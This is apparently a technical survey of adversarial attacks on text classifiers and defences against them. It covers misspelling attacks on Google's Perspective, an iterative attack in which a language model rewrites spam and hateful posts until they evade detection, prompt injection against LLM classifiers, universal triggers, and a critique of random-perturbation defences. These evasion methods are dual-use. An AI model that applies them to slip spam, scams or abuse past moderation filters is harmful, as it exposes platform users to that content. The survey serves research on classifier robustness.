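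The researchers chose the changes by hand and tried only a few phrases, so the test gives no reliable success rate. They noticed that a change that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an attacker could build up a stock of altered words in advance and would then rarely need to query the service. Perspective also gave high scores to harmless statements. When Hosseini and colleagues negated the same phrases, for example by changing "stupid" to "not stupid", the scores stayed between 65% and 84%.

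Gröndahl and colleagues used larger datasets and automated the changes. They tested seven hate-speech models from earlier papers with six simple attacks, none of which queries the model. The table shows F1 scores on the hateful class for two of the models. An F1 score combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The character model counts short sequences of letters in Wikipedia comments, and the word model is a recurrent neural network trained on tweets.

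| Change to the hateful posts | Character model | Character model, retrained | Word model | Word model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Letters swapped inside words | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 10–50 common words added at the end | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Retraining the models on examples of the same attack helped in most cases. It did not help the word model when posts had no spaces, because each post became one long unknown word. BERT and later models break such strings into familiar pieces, so they probably handle these posts better.

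The last attack adds friendly words to a hateful post. The post stays hateful, because an insult makes a post hateful even when the rest of it is friendly. But a classifier that weighs the evidence for both labels will still count the friendly words as evidence that the post is harmless. Random changes to the input would probably help little here, since they would leave most of the added words intact.

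Gröndahl and colleagues also repeated the nine tests on Perspective. The altered phrases that had scored 2% to 20% in 2017 now scored between 38% and 94%, so Google had evidently improved the service. When they then removed the spaces from each phrase and added one friendly word, all nine scores fell below 40%, the limit for the label "unlikely to be considered toxic".

Eight of those nine scores were between 35% and 37%, although the phrases were quite different. A year earlier, Hosseini and colleagues had found that Perspective gave most misspelled and random words a score of 34%. The combined attack probably worked by making each phrase unrecognisable, so Perspective gave it roughly the same score as any unknown word.

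Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested an updated version and still found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxic language. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement since the 2017 tests. Gröndahl and colleagues did measure higher scores, but their retest used misspellings, while *Not-in-Perspective* concentrates on negated phrases. Google may have fixed much of the problem with misspellings but little of the problem with negation.

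### Misspellings collected from real users

TextBugger and similar attacks generate misspellings by rule. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences that people had written online. People stretch or hyphenate words, capitalise part of a word to mock someone, or spell words as they sound.

The ANTHRO attack finds variants of a word using an extended version of Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The extended version also recognises symbols that look like letters, and can keep more than one letter at the start. ANTHRO then selects spellings that have the same code and are at most one character edit away from the original. The rest of the attack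 works much like TextBugger.

Le and colleagues tested the attacks on datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. They also attacked classifiers that first cleaned the text by replacing accented and lookalike characters with plain letters and then applying a neural spelling corrector. The table shows success rates averaged over the three datasets.

| Source of the misspellings | BERT | BERT with clean-up | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with clean-up |
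|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| Real users (ANTHRO) | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| Real users and TextBugger combined | 89% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

Users' misspellings worked better on RoBERTa partly because RoBERTa, unlike the tested version of BERT, distinguishes capital from small letters. Cleaning up the text nearly eliminated DeepWordBug's successes but barely affected ANTHRO's on RoBERTa. ANTHRO tries many spellings of each word, so it needs only one that the corrector misses.

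In the 2018 static evaluations on commercial services, TextBugger's success rates on IMDB were below 33% when a spell-checker was used. In this targeted evaluation, TextBugger still succeeded about two thirds of the time. The type of evaluation may explain only part of the gap, because the texts and spell-checkers also differ.

As a defence, Le and colleagues trained a classifier that received only the sound code of each word, and ANTHRO's average success rate against it was about 10%. But TextBugger's misspellings often change how a word sounds, and when the attacker could use both ANTHRO and TextBugger, success rose to 86% on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying. BERT trained on users' misspellings from a separate collection of comments was more resistant to the combined attack, which still succeeded in 72% and 67% of cases, respectively.

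The same attacks worked on commercial services. ANTHRO changed the result of Google's sentiment service in 80% of cases, and the combined attack did so in 86%. Le and colleagues also compared random and chosen changes on Perspective, using 200 toxic comments. Replacing a random half of the words in each comment with users' misspellings lowered the service's precision from 0.95 to 0.82. The combined attack, which selected the words and spellings, lowered it to 0.12. All 200 comments were toxic, so "precision" here presumably means the share that the service recognised as toxic. Defences that randomly change the input depend on this difference, because their changes must do much less damage than an attacker's chosen ones.

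Readers also seem to find users' misspellings more natural. Le and colleagues showed people an original comment with two altered versions, one by ANTHRO and one by TextBugger. People more often judged ANTHRO's version to be closer in meaning to the original and more likely to have been written by a human. Many said the spellings resembled real typing errors, and some had seen them on Reddit or YouTube.

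### A common test for credibility classifiers

Results on one application may not carry over to another. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion point out that a fake-news classifier was harder for TextFooler to fool than classifiers for sentiment or news topics. Earlier studies of misinformation detectors had nearly all used different data, models and attacks, so they built a common benchmark, BODEGA, with four tasks and around 400 texts per task for attackers to alter. In three of the tasks, classifiers must recognise one-sided news articles, sentences with propaganda techniques, and false claims presented with evidence. The fourth, the only one that uses social media posts, is to recognise Twitter threads that spread rumours.

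BODEGA scores each altered text by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \text{label changed} \times \text{similarity of meaning} \times \text{similarity of characters}$$

An attack's score is the average, over all posts, of the product of three numbers. The first is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 otherwise. The second is the similarity in meaning between the original and altered posts, estimated by a language model. The third is their similarity in characters, based on the Levenshtein distance. If an attack changes 90% of the labels and the product of the two similarities averages 0.5 when it succeeds, it scores 0.45. An attack that changes only 60% of the labels but averages 0.8 scores 0.48 and ranks higher.

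In one BODEGA example, a classifier labelled a sentence as propaganda with 94.8% confidence. The sentence began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and called the Trump administration firm towards Russia. After testing 26 versions, BERT-Attack reversed the label by replacing "Despite" with "Given". This changed the logic of the sentence, but a reader would still recognise the loaded wording. A change in meaning is therefore less serious on some tasks than in a sentiment test.

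Larger models were often easier to attack. Attacks on GEMMA, a family of language models from Google, were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. Greater size alone evidently does not make a classifier robust, but GEMMA is small by the standards of 2026, so the result may not hold for current large models.

A 2024 competition at the CheckThat! laboratory, part of the annual CLEF evaluation campaign, used BODEGA to compare attacks. According to *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), the teams had to alter texts to fool BERT, RoBERTa and an older recurrent network while preserving the meaning. The best entries replaced words one by one with suggestions from a language model. Human readers found that the replacements often changed the meaning of whole phrases. The automatic similarity measures agreed poorly with the readers' judgements, so high BODEGA scores need a manual check.

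Word-replacement attacks of this kind can also need several thousand queries for one text, far more than a platform would tolerate. Przybyła and colleagues therefore limited the attacker to 50 in their later work. On a long news article, BERT-Attack can use all 50 before it finishes ranking the words, so they also tested a version that picks words at random. Their own attack, TREPAT, takes its changes from a language model's rewordings and outperformed the others under this limit, especially on news articles. An attacker can also save queries by practising on the same classifier to learn which changes work, but may have to start again whenever the platform updates it.

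### Hiding an author's gender and age

Users can also alter their own posts to protect themselves. Advertisers and others can train a classifier to predict a user's gender, age or location from their posts. *Turning Attacks into Protection* (Li, Chen and Wu, 2021) presents a tool that rewords a post until such a classifier's prediction is wrong. The tool uses genetic search to replace at most a quarter of the words with near-synonyms or small misspellings.

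| Attribute and text | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, tweets | 14 words | 62.3% | 15.6% | 1.7 |
| Gender, blogs | 36 words | 69.2% | 8.2% | 3.2 |
| Age group, blogs | 54 words | 72.9% | 18.6% | 6.5 |

For about 64% of the tweets where the tool succeeded, changing one word was enough. Fifteen volunteers judged 82.5% of the altered texts readable, compared with 84.7% of the originals. They gave the similarity in meaning an average rating of 2.99 on a scale from 1 to 4.

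But the low accuracy does not guarantee privacy. Each attribute had only two possible values, so an observer who knew that everyone used the tool could reverse the classifier's answers and be right about 84% of the time on the altered tweets, more often than without the tool. Users would be better protected if the classifier's accuracy were around 50%, the level of chance.

The tool must also query the classifier it is meant to mislead, and a user rarely has access to an advertiser's model. In practice, the tool would have to reword the post using a substitute model, and the changes might not fool the real one. Li, Chen and Wu acknowledge that spelling correction or adversarial training could weaken the protection.

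### Evidence from live platforms

None of these experiments placed an altered post on a live platform. Hosseini, Gröndahl, Le and their colleagues did query services in public use, which gives stronger evidence than testing a model they had trained themselves. But platforms do not always decide by a service's score alone. The New York Times, for example, planned to use Perspective to flag comments for human moderators, who could easily read a misspelled insult.

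Xie and colleagues mention a real tweet that moved the stock market. In April 2013, a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, and shares lost $136 billion within a minute. They note that this was not an adversarial attack. The hacker did not try to disguise the message from a classifier, since the false news itself caused the loss.

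There is better evidence that people write the kinds of misspelling used in attacks. Le and colleagues generated variants of offensive words with each method and looked for them in real Reddit and news comments. On Reddit, they counted a variant only if at least 50 people had used it. In the news comments, they searched for variants of a much longer list of words.

| Source of the misspellings | Found on Reddit | Found in 34 million news comments |
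|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.3% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| Real users (ANTHRO) | 82.4% | 55.7% |

ANTHRO has an advantage here because its spellings came from online comments. The counts also do not show why people wrote them. Some may have wanted to avoid a filter, while others wanted to emphasise a word or mock someone. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of such spellings, therefore treats them as "perturbations" whether or not they fool a classifier.

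*Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes political activists on the Chinese platform Weibo who deliberately evade censorship by replacing censored words with others that sound the same but are written differently. Readers can work out the intended word, but a program searching for the censored one finds no match. The activists were evading a keyword list, which is much easier than evading a trained classifier.

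## Attacks written by large language models

A large language model can rewrite a whole post instead of replacing its words one at a time. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) give the example of a spam text message about an important customer service announcement that urges people to call a freephone number at once. The rewritten version politely mentions changes to a subscription's billing and asks the reader to call the same number to confirm a few details. The two messages share little apart from the number. The new one has no misspellings for a spell-checker to correct, and no single replaced word reveals the attack.

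### Rewriting until the label changes

Sultana and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two general language models that can classify a text when a prompt describes the task. Their attacker sees only the label. The more elaborate of their two attacks, Dynamic Deceptor, works as follows:

1. The attacker sends the original text to the classifier and continues only if the label is correct.
2. A language model explains what in the text probably led to this label, for example the phrases "free offer" and "limited time" in a spam message.
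3. A second prompt turns the explanation into instructions for rewriting this particular text.
4. A third prompt produces the new text from those instructions.
5. A fourth prompt rates how similar the two texts are in meaning, from 1 to 10. The new text needs at least 7 when GPT-4o does the rating and 6 when Llama does.
6. If the label has not changed or the rating is too low, the attacker returns to step 2 with this feedback, for up to eight rounds.

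The same language model can handle all four prompts. Static Deceptor, the simpler attack, skips steps 2 and 3. In each round, the model receives a fixed instruction and feedback on whether its last attempt changed the label and was similar enough to the original text. With GPT-4o, Static Deceptor cost about 1.5 cents per text, compared with 7 cents for Dynamic Deceptor.

The two attacks were tested on recognising spam, hateful or offensive tweets, toxic comments and false political claims, but not on sentiment analysis. The table shows their success rates when the same model is both attacker and classifier, counting only texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

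| Task | Llama-3-70B, dynamic | Llama-3-70B, static | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5% | 74.0% | 51.5% | 25.3% |
| Spam, second collection | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.4% | 44.1% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 98.9% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 92.0% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| False political claims | 100% | 100% | 65.5% | 63.1% |

Dynamic Deceptor already had considerable success before the first round of feedback, so much of its effect probably comes from the explanation in step 2. Fluent wording alone does not explain these results. PromptAttack, an earlier method that uses a language model to produce typos, synonyms or paraphrases without telling it what the classifier reacts to, succeeded in at most 1.2% of cases on either model.

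Sultana and colleagues also tried prompt injection, which adds text telling the model to ignore its task and give a particular answer. This worked in 38% to 100% of cases on Llama, depending on the task, but in at most 5.8% on GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give an operator's instructions priority over text from users.

An attacker does not need to know which model a platform uses. When GPT-4o rewrote the texts and Llama classified them, Dynamic Deceptor still succeeded in 48% to 93% of cases. Sultana and colleagues then tested the successful texts on other classifiers not used in the attack, including a BERT model for toxic comments and a hate-speech model from 2017.

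| Task | Texts by Llama-3-70B that also fooled the other classifier | Texts by GPT-4o that also fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 82.0% | 86.3% |
| Spam, second collection | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 100% | 100% |
| Toxic comments | 90.9% | 68.5% |
| False political claims | 100% | 72.0% |

These percentages leave out the texts that failed against the first model. Of GPT-4o's spam text messages, 51.5% fooled the first model and 86.3% of those transferred, which is about 44% of all the messages attacked. The spam classifier also missed about 10% of unaltered spam. The rates are still far higher than for TextBugger's film reviews, of which about 15% to 40% also fooled commercial services.

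Texts altered by word replacement often lie just across the boundary between the classes, while texts rewritten by a language model seem to lie much further across. Random changes to a few words would probably restore the correct label for fewer of the rewritten texts. But a text can also move far across the boundary because the rewrite removed the offensive or false content.

### Whether the offence survives the rewriting

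One tweet in the experiment insulted a woman and rated her six out of ten. In step 3, the language model asked for a respectful version with no hateful or offensive language. The new tweet called her "this person" and kept the rating. A classifier that labels this version inoffensive is arguably correct, so the attack has changed the correct label as well as the classifier's output. Another attack changed a claim that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee to a claim that he had supported it, which would need a separate fact-check.

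Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive, and that the false claims sometimes gained fictional details. GPT-4o nevertheless rated its own rewritten tweets 8.6 out of 10 on average for similarity to the originals. The success rates above 90% for hateful tweets are therefore weak evidence of how easily real abuse would get through.

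Older similarity measures would not have solved the problem. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses as its sentence filter, gives a similarity of 0.82 to two sentences, one calling a project a complete success and the other calling the same project a complete failure. The spam message and its polite rewrite score only 0.29, although both are meant to get the reader to call the same number. GPT-4o rated the opposite pair 1 out of 10, so it recognises a reversed meaning much better. It seems less reliable when a rewrite keeps the topic and drops the insult.

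Spam is a more convincing case, because a scam reworded politely is still spam. The attacks succeeded on 25% to 75% of spam messages. Some of these successes are doubtful too. The rewritten messages often had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers, and the classifier might detect the spam again once the sender puts them back. Many of the messages Llama wrote for Static Deceptor also kept only fragments of the original.

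Sultana and colleagues tested three defences against the rewritten texts. The first measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the wording, and rejects texts above a set limit. With the limit set to reject 1% of ordinary texts, it missed at least 91% of Dynamic Deceptor's texts and 77% of Static Deceptor's. The second prompts a language model to check whether someone has tampered with the text. It caught every prompt injection, but it missed at least 92% of the rewritten texts and sometimes flagged more than 30% of the unaltered ones.

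The third defence paraphrases each incoming text before classification. It restored the correct label for at most 25% of Dynamic Deceptor's successful attacks and 40% of Static Deceptor's, with the best results on spam. For hateful tweets and toxic comments, it restored less than 8%. Language models tend to soften such texts when they paraphrase them, so this defence may remove the little abuse that remains after the attack.

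### Changing the tone of a news article

An attack can also change a text's sentiment to mislead a classifier that detects something else, such as fake news. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) prompts a language model to rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing any facts. The correct label should stay the same, because an article's truth does not depend on its tone.

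An expert compared 30 of the rewritten articles, ten for each tone, with their originals. The neutral versions kept all the facts, but three of the ten negative ones changed some, mostly in quotations, which are hard to make negative without misquoting the speaker.

In the first test, true articles became negative and false ones positive. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the true and false classes on political articles from PolitiFact and celebrity news from GossipCop. SheepDog is a detector trained to ignore a publisher's style. The two language models had no training for the task.

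| Detector | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, new tone | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, new tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| SheepDog | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The rewriting did not use any detector's output, so this is a static evaluation. The trained detectors' scores fell the most, probably because these detectors had learned to associate tone with truth. On PolitiFact, RoBERTa's score fell from above Llama's to below it.

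However, someone who spreads false news controls only the false articles. Tahmasebi and colleagues counted how often a new tone changed Llama's answers, and those counts show how many articles of each kind it recognised:

| Tone | False articles recognised, PolitiFact (of 45) | False articles recognised, GossipCop (of 792) | True articles recognised, GossipCop (of 792) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 267 | 633 |
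| Positive | 25 | 438 | 391 |
| Negative | 30 | 505 | 361 |
| Neutral | 16 | 201 | 630 |

When articles had a positive or negative tone, Llama recognised more of the false ones than before, but its score fell because it also rejected many true ones. Only a neutral tone helped false articles avoid detection. A writer of fake news would therefore do best to imitate the neutral tone of a news agency, which also takes little effort.

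Tahmasebi and colleagues propose a defence called AdSent, which uses a language model to rewrite articles in a neutral tone. Llama-3.1-8B learns to classify the rewritten training articles, and the system rewrites each new article the same way before classifying it. On neutral versions of the PolitiFact articles, AdSent scored 0.88, compared with 0.83 for SheepDog and 0.59 for Llama without training. On the original articles, both AdSent and SheepDog scored 0.90.

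AdSent recognised about 84% of the false PolitiFact articles, whether or not they had been neutralised. SheepDog recognised 98% of the neutralised false articles, but it also labelled 31% of the true articles as false. On GossipCop it labelled 93% of the true articles as false, and its score fell to 0.40, while AdSent's was about 0.78. AdSent also scored higher than SheepDog on articles that another language model had rewritten in the style of well-known publishers, which is the kind of change SheepDog was built to handle.

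It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the neutral rewriting, because the comparison has no Llama model trained on the original articles. Ordinary training might account for much of the gain over the untrained model. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so one article changes accuracy by more than one percentage point. An attacker who could query AdSent might also find false articles that still pass after neutral rewriting. Testing for this would require a targeted evaluation.

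### An attack that learns from the classifier

TextFooler and BERT-Attack choose their candidate words in the same way for every classifier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, instead train the attacker on the classifier it will face. Their attacker is a BERT model that proposes replacements for words or parts of words. It learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely in future when it earns a high reward. The reward for turning a text $x$ into $x'$ is

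$$r = \alpha\,[C(y \mid x) - C(y \mid x')] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Sim}(x, x')$$

Here $C(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label, $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the similarity of the texts, and the weight $\alpha$ balances the two. During the attack, the program ranks the tokens by importance, as TextFooler does with words, and tries up to 40 replacements for each of the top three.

The experiments with classifiers tested BERT on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack on two standard datasets.

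| Attack | Accuracy, SNLI | Queries per text | Accuracy, MNLI (matched) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.0% | 13 | 0.9% | 15 |
| RL-ATTACK without training | 5.7% | 18 | 3.0% | 14 |
| BERT-Attack | 5.7% | 16 | 7.9% | 19 |
| TextFooler | 4.0% | 60 | 9.6% | 78 |

Training thus lowered accuracy by only two to four percentage points. The query counts exclude the training, which also requires the classifier's probabilities for many altered texts. If a platform limits queries, an attacker would need a private copy of the classifier for training.

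Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in these experiments, so the reward did not depend on similarity. The altered texts still scored higher on similarity than TextFooler's, because the attack changed so few tokens. But the attack has no grammar check. In one example, it replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", and BERT no longer classified one sentence as following from the other. A spell-checker would probably catch "peopleg", but not a fluent rewrite.

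### Phrases that work on any review

A universal trigger is a short phrase that an attacker can put in front of any text to change its label. Finding one requires access to the model's weights, but anyone can then copy it into a review without querying the model. An early trigger for sentiment classifiers was "zoning tapping fiennes", which no reader would mistake for part of a review.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, looked for triggers that read more like English. They kept only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective and noun, and used the language model GPT-2 to penalise unlikely phrases. The experiments are probably several years older than the paper, since its newest reference dates from 2021 and the attack builds on code from 2019 for classifiers of an older type than BERT.

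Putting the trigger "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of positive film-review sentences cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 91% to about 4%. Triggers such as "wondrously radiant vitality" cut its accuracy on negative sentences from 89% to 12%. These phrases are fairly grammatical, but they express an opinion. A review that begins with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and goes on to praise the film is at best mixed, and a reader might well call it negative. Simply writing "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy on the positive sentences to 38%.

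Arockiaraj and colleagues also retrained the classifier for 100 rounds, adding newly found triggers to the training texts each time. Accuracy on negative sentences with triggers rose from 3% to 49%, so the attack still succeeded about half the time. Accuracy on ordinary sentences did not fall.

### Language models as sentiment classifiers

Attacks such as TextFooler need the model's probabilities, which commercial language models often don't return. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) estimate them by asking the model how sure it is. They request up to 20 guesses at the label, each with a confidence from "lowest" to "highest", and weight the guesses by confidence. The estimated probability of "positive" is its share of the total weight. The attack replaces up to five words with synonyms, keeping each synonym that lowers the estimate for the current label.

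Formento and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with SST-2 as one of three datasets. They report that it succeeded more often and needed fewer queries than an earlier attack that used only labels. Word replacement therefore still works on small language models, and hiding the probabilities does not fully prevent an attacker from estimating them.

Misspellings seem to have lost more of their effectiveness than word replacements. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) ran DeepWordBug and BAE against three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. DeepWordBug's misspellings generally lowered accuracy less than BAE's word replacements, whereas on BERT, DeepWordBug had been about as successful as TextFooler. However, the language models were answering exam questions, where a misspelt word may matter less than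 in a one-sentence review.

Texts that fool BERT often fail to fool a larger model. In a test in *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o apparently gave between 61% and 93% of texts altered to mislead BERT their original label, depending on the attack and the dataset. However, in the static evaluation by Si and colleagues, a BERT model retrained with a new random seed labelled about 76% of such texts correctly. Being a different model from the one attacked may therefore explain GPT-4o's result as much as being a better model does.

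Language models also have a weakness that BERT classifiers lack, because they can follow instructions in the text they are supposed to classify. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) reports how prompt injection affected three of them on sentiment classification:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 82.5% |

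GPT-5, the newest of the three, lost by far the most accuracy. The proposed defence replaces the labels "positive" and "negative" with another pair of words, so that an injected instruction no longer names a valid answer. For GPT-5, this raised average accuracy under attack from about 50% to 58% when the new words also suggested good and bad, but lowered it to 23% when they were unrelated to good and bad.

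For newer systems, the closest evidence on rewording still comes from the two tests of the decision model Jev from 2026. The combined attacks of Lan and colleagues succeeded 73.5% of the time, and the synonyms or paraphrases of Hu and colleagues at most 9.1%. Neither figure can fairly be compared with TextFooler's 86.6% on BERT, because the texts, attacks and checks all differ.

No known experiment runs the same rewording attack, on the same reviews, against both BERT and a general-purpose language model of 2026. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested current models such as gpt-6-luna, but with injected instructions and on news topics. Current models probably resist misspellings and simple synonyms better than BERT did, but it is unknown how well they resist an attacker who keeps rewriting a review until the label changes.

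## Random edits and sentence voting on film reviews: the Swenor and Kalita experiment

A random input defence treats all incoming texts alike, so a platform can use it without first identifying altered ones. Swenor and Kalita (2021), in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, built two such defences for film reviews and tested both against seven attacks from the BERT era. They reported that accuracy returned to its original level for six of the attacks.

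Both defences assume that a person can usually tell whether a review is favourable from a few key sentences, so they classify sentences one by one and take a vote. They also assume that attackers usually change only a few words. The defender does not know which words were changed, so Swenor and Kalita edit words at random, hoping to hit the altered ones and cancel their effect. Neither defence requires retraining, so a platform could put either in front of an existing sentiment classifier.

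### Seven copies of every sentence

The Random Perturbations Defense works as follows:

1. Split the review into its sentences.
2. Make $l = 7$ copies of each sentence.
3. Pick a random word in a copy and apply a random edit to it. Repeat this until the copy has had $k = 5$ edits, and do the same for every other copy.
4. Classify each copy separately as positive or negative.
5. Return the label that most of the copies received.

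There are three possible edits. A spelling correction fixes the word if it is misspelt and otherwise leaves it alone. A synonym edit replaces the word with a random synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A deletion removes the word.

A review with ten sentences gives 70 copies and 350 edits. The algorithm also computes a certainty, the share of copies whose label matches the final one. If 52 of the 70 copies are classified as positive, it returns "positive" with a certainty of 0.74.

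In the invented TextFooler example, the attacker changed a favourable review to "A quaint film with a crafty script and a moving finale". In one copy of this sentence, two synonym edits might change "film" to "movie" and "crafty" to "sly", a deletion might remove the last "a", and two spelling checks might change nothing. The result would be "A quaint movie with a sly script and moving finale". The defence has replaced one of the attacker's two words, but "sly" is no closer than "crafty" to the original "clever".

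Five edits are a lot for a short sentence. If all words and all three types of edit are equally likely to be chosen, the word "loved" in "I loved every single minute" is deleted from nearly 30% of the copies.

### Forty-one random sentences with one edit each

Swenor and Kalita modelled their other algorithm, the Increased Randomness Defense, on random forests, in which many decision trees vote and each tree learns from a random sample of the data. The algorithm copies a random sentence from the review and applies one random edit to a random word of the copy. It repeats this until it has 41 copies, and it can pick the same original sentence more than once. It then classifies the copies and returns the majority label.

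In a review with ten sentences, the Increased Randomness Defense picks each sentence about four times on average, and the chance that it never picks a particular sentence is only 1.3%. It therefore covers nearly the whole review with 41 edits, while the Random Perturbations Defense makes 350. Swenor and Kalita report that the Random Perturbations Defense took nearly four times as long to run.

### The published results

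Swenor and Kalita used the TextAttack library to alter 100 randomly chosen IMDB reviews with each attack, except the Kuleshov attack, for which they had only 77. That attack replaces 10% to 30% of the words with synonyms. FasterGeneticAlgorithm is a version of the genetic attack. They ran the altered reviews through each defence five times. The table shows the average accuracy and standard deviation across the five runs. Without an attack or a defence, accuracy was 80%.

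| Attack | No defence | Random Perturbations Defense | Increased Randomness Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 33% | 80.8% ± 1.47 | 78.4% ± 3.14 |
| DeepWordBug | 34% | 76.6% ± 1.85 | 76.8% ± 2.64 |
| FasterGeneticAlgorithm | 44% | 82.2% ± 1.72 | 82.8% ± 2.48 |
| Kuleshov | 0% | 60.0% ± 2.24 | 66.2% ± 4.65 |
| PWWS | 0% | 81.8% ± 1.17 | 79.2% ± 1.72 |
| TextBugger | 6% | 79.2% ± 2.32 | 77.0% ± 2.97 |
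| TextFooler | 1% | 83.2% ± 2.48 | 80.2% ± 2.48 |

TextFooler cut the classifier's accuracy to 1%, and the Random Perturbations Defense raised it to slightly above its original level. Only Kuleshov's attack kept accuracy clearly below that level with both defences.

Swenor and Kalita call their results comparable to those of three defences that require special training or encodings. They report that one, the Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble, brought older networks to within 10% of their original accuracy on IMDB, and that the other two came within 3%. Those figures come from different models and attacks, so they cannot show which defence is best. All three were designed to counter synonym replacement, whereas Swenor and Kalita also tested misspellings.

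### How precise the figures are

The following calculations and objections are an analysis of the published figures and algorithms. Swenor and Kalita do not make them.

With 100 reviews and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or four percentage points. Another random sample of 100 reviews could thus easily have given 76% or 84%. The results for the six attacks other than Kuleshov's lie between 76.6% and 83.2%, so most of the differences between them may be chance. For Kuleshov's attack the standard error is about 5.6 points. The gap of 20 points under the Random Perturbations Defense is more than three times as large and probably real.

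Running the defence five times does not reduce this error, because each run uses the same reviews. The standard deviations in the table measure only how much the random edits change the result on these reviews, not how much the result would vary with a different set of reviews.

Swenor and Kalita compared the defended accuracy with the original 80% using a t-test, which weighs a difference against the spread of the measurements. With the Random Perturbations Defense, they found significant gains for FasterGeneticAlgorithm, PWWS and TextFooler, and they say accuracy returned to normal for DeepWordBug. But relative to the spread between runs, the 3.4-point shortfall for DeepWordBug is larger than any of the three gains, so it should also be significant if they are. More likely, none of the four differences is meaningful, since all are smaller than the sampling error.

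The tests that Swenor and Kalita used to choose their settings raise another question. They tried three settings of the Random Perturbations Defense on reviews altered by BAE:

| Copies per sentence | Edits per copy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 55% |
| 7 | 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |

They explain that larger values changed the text too much, but each copy gets five edits whether there are seven copies or ten. Three more copies of each sentence should only make the vote a little more stable, so they cannot plausibly cause a 29-point drop. Sampling error on 100 reviews cannot explain it either. Perhaps these trial runs used far fewer reviews, or something else changed between them. Until someone explains the drop, the good results with seven copies are hard to rely on.

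The trial runs for the Increased Randomness Defense look more like noise. Accuracy was 67% with 10 draws, and from 20 to 45 draws it varied between 72% and 82% with no clear trend. It was 82% with 40 draws and 77% with 41, although one extra sentence can hardly matter. Swenor and Kalita chose 41, an odd number, which at least rules out a tied vote.

### Two propositions about overcoming an attack

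Swenor and Kalita also give a mathematical argument for each defence. They model an attack as $a$ random changes to a review with $N$ sentences of $m$ words each, and write

$$P_{attack} = \frac{a}{N m}$$

This is already a poor model of the attacks in the experiment, which pick the words that matter most to the classifier. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy far less when it chose words at random.

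Their first proposition states that the Random Perturbations Defense overcomes the attack because its own probability of changing words is greater than $P_{attack}$. They give that probability as

$$P_{RPD} = \frac{N \, l \; m!}{k!\,(m-k)!}$$

For a review with ten sentences of 20 words, seven copies and five edits, the formula gives $10 \times 7 \times 15{,}504$, or 1,085,280, which cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1. The factorials count the ways to choose five words out of 20, and the formula multiplies this count by the number of copies.

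The result is so large that it exceeds $P_{attack}$ for practically any setting. With five copies and two edits, the formula gives 9,500, so the defence should overcome the attack there too, but accuracy in the trial runs was only 55%.

For the Increased Randomness Defense, where $k$ now stands for the number of draws, Swenor and Kalita give the probability as

$$P_{IRD} = \frac{k}{N m}$$

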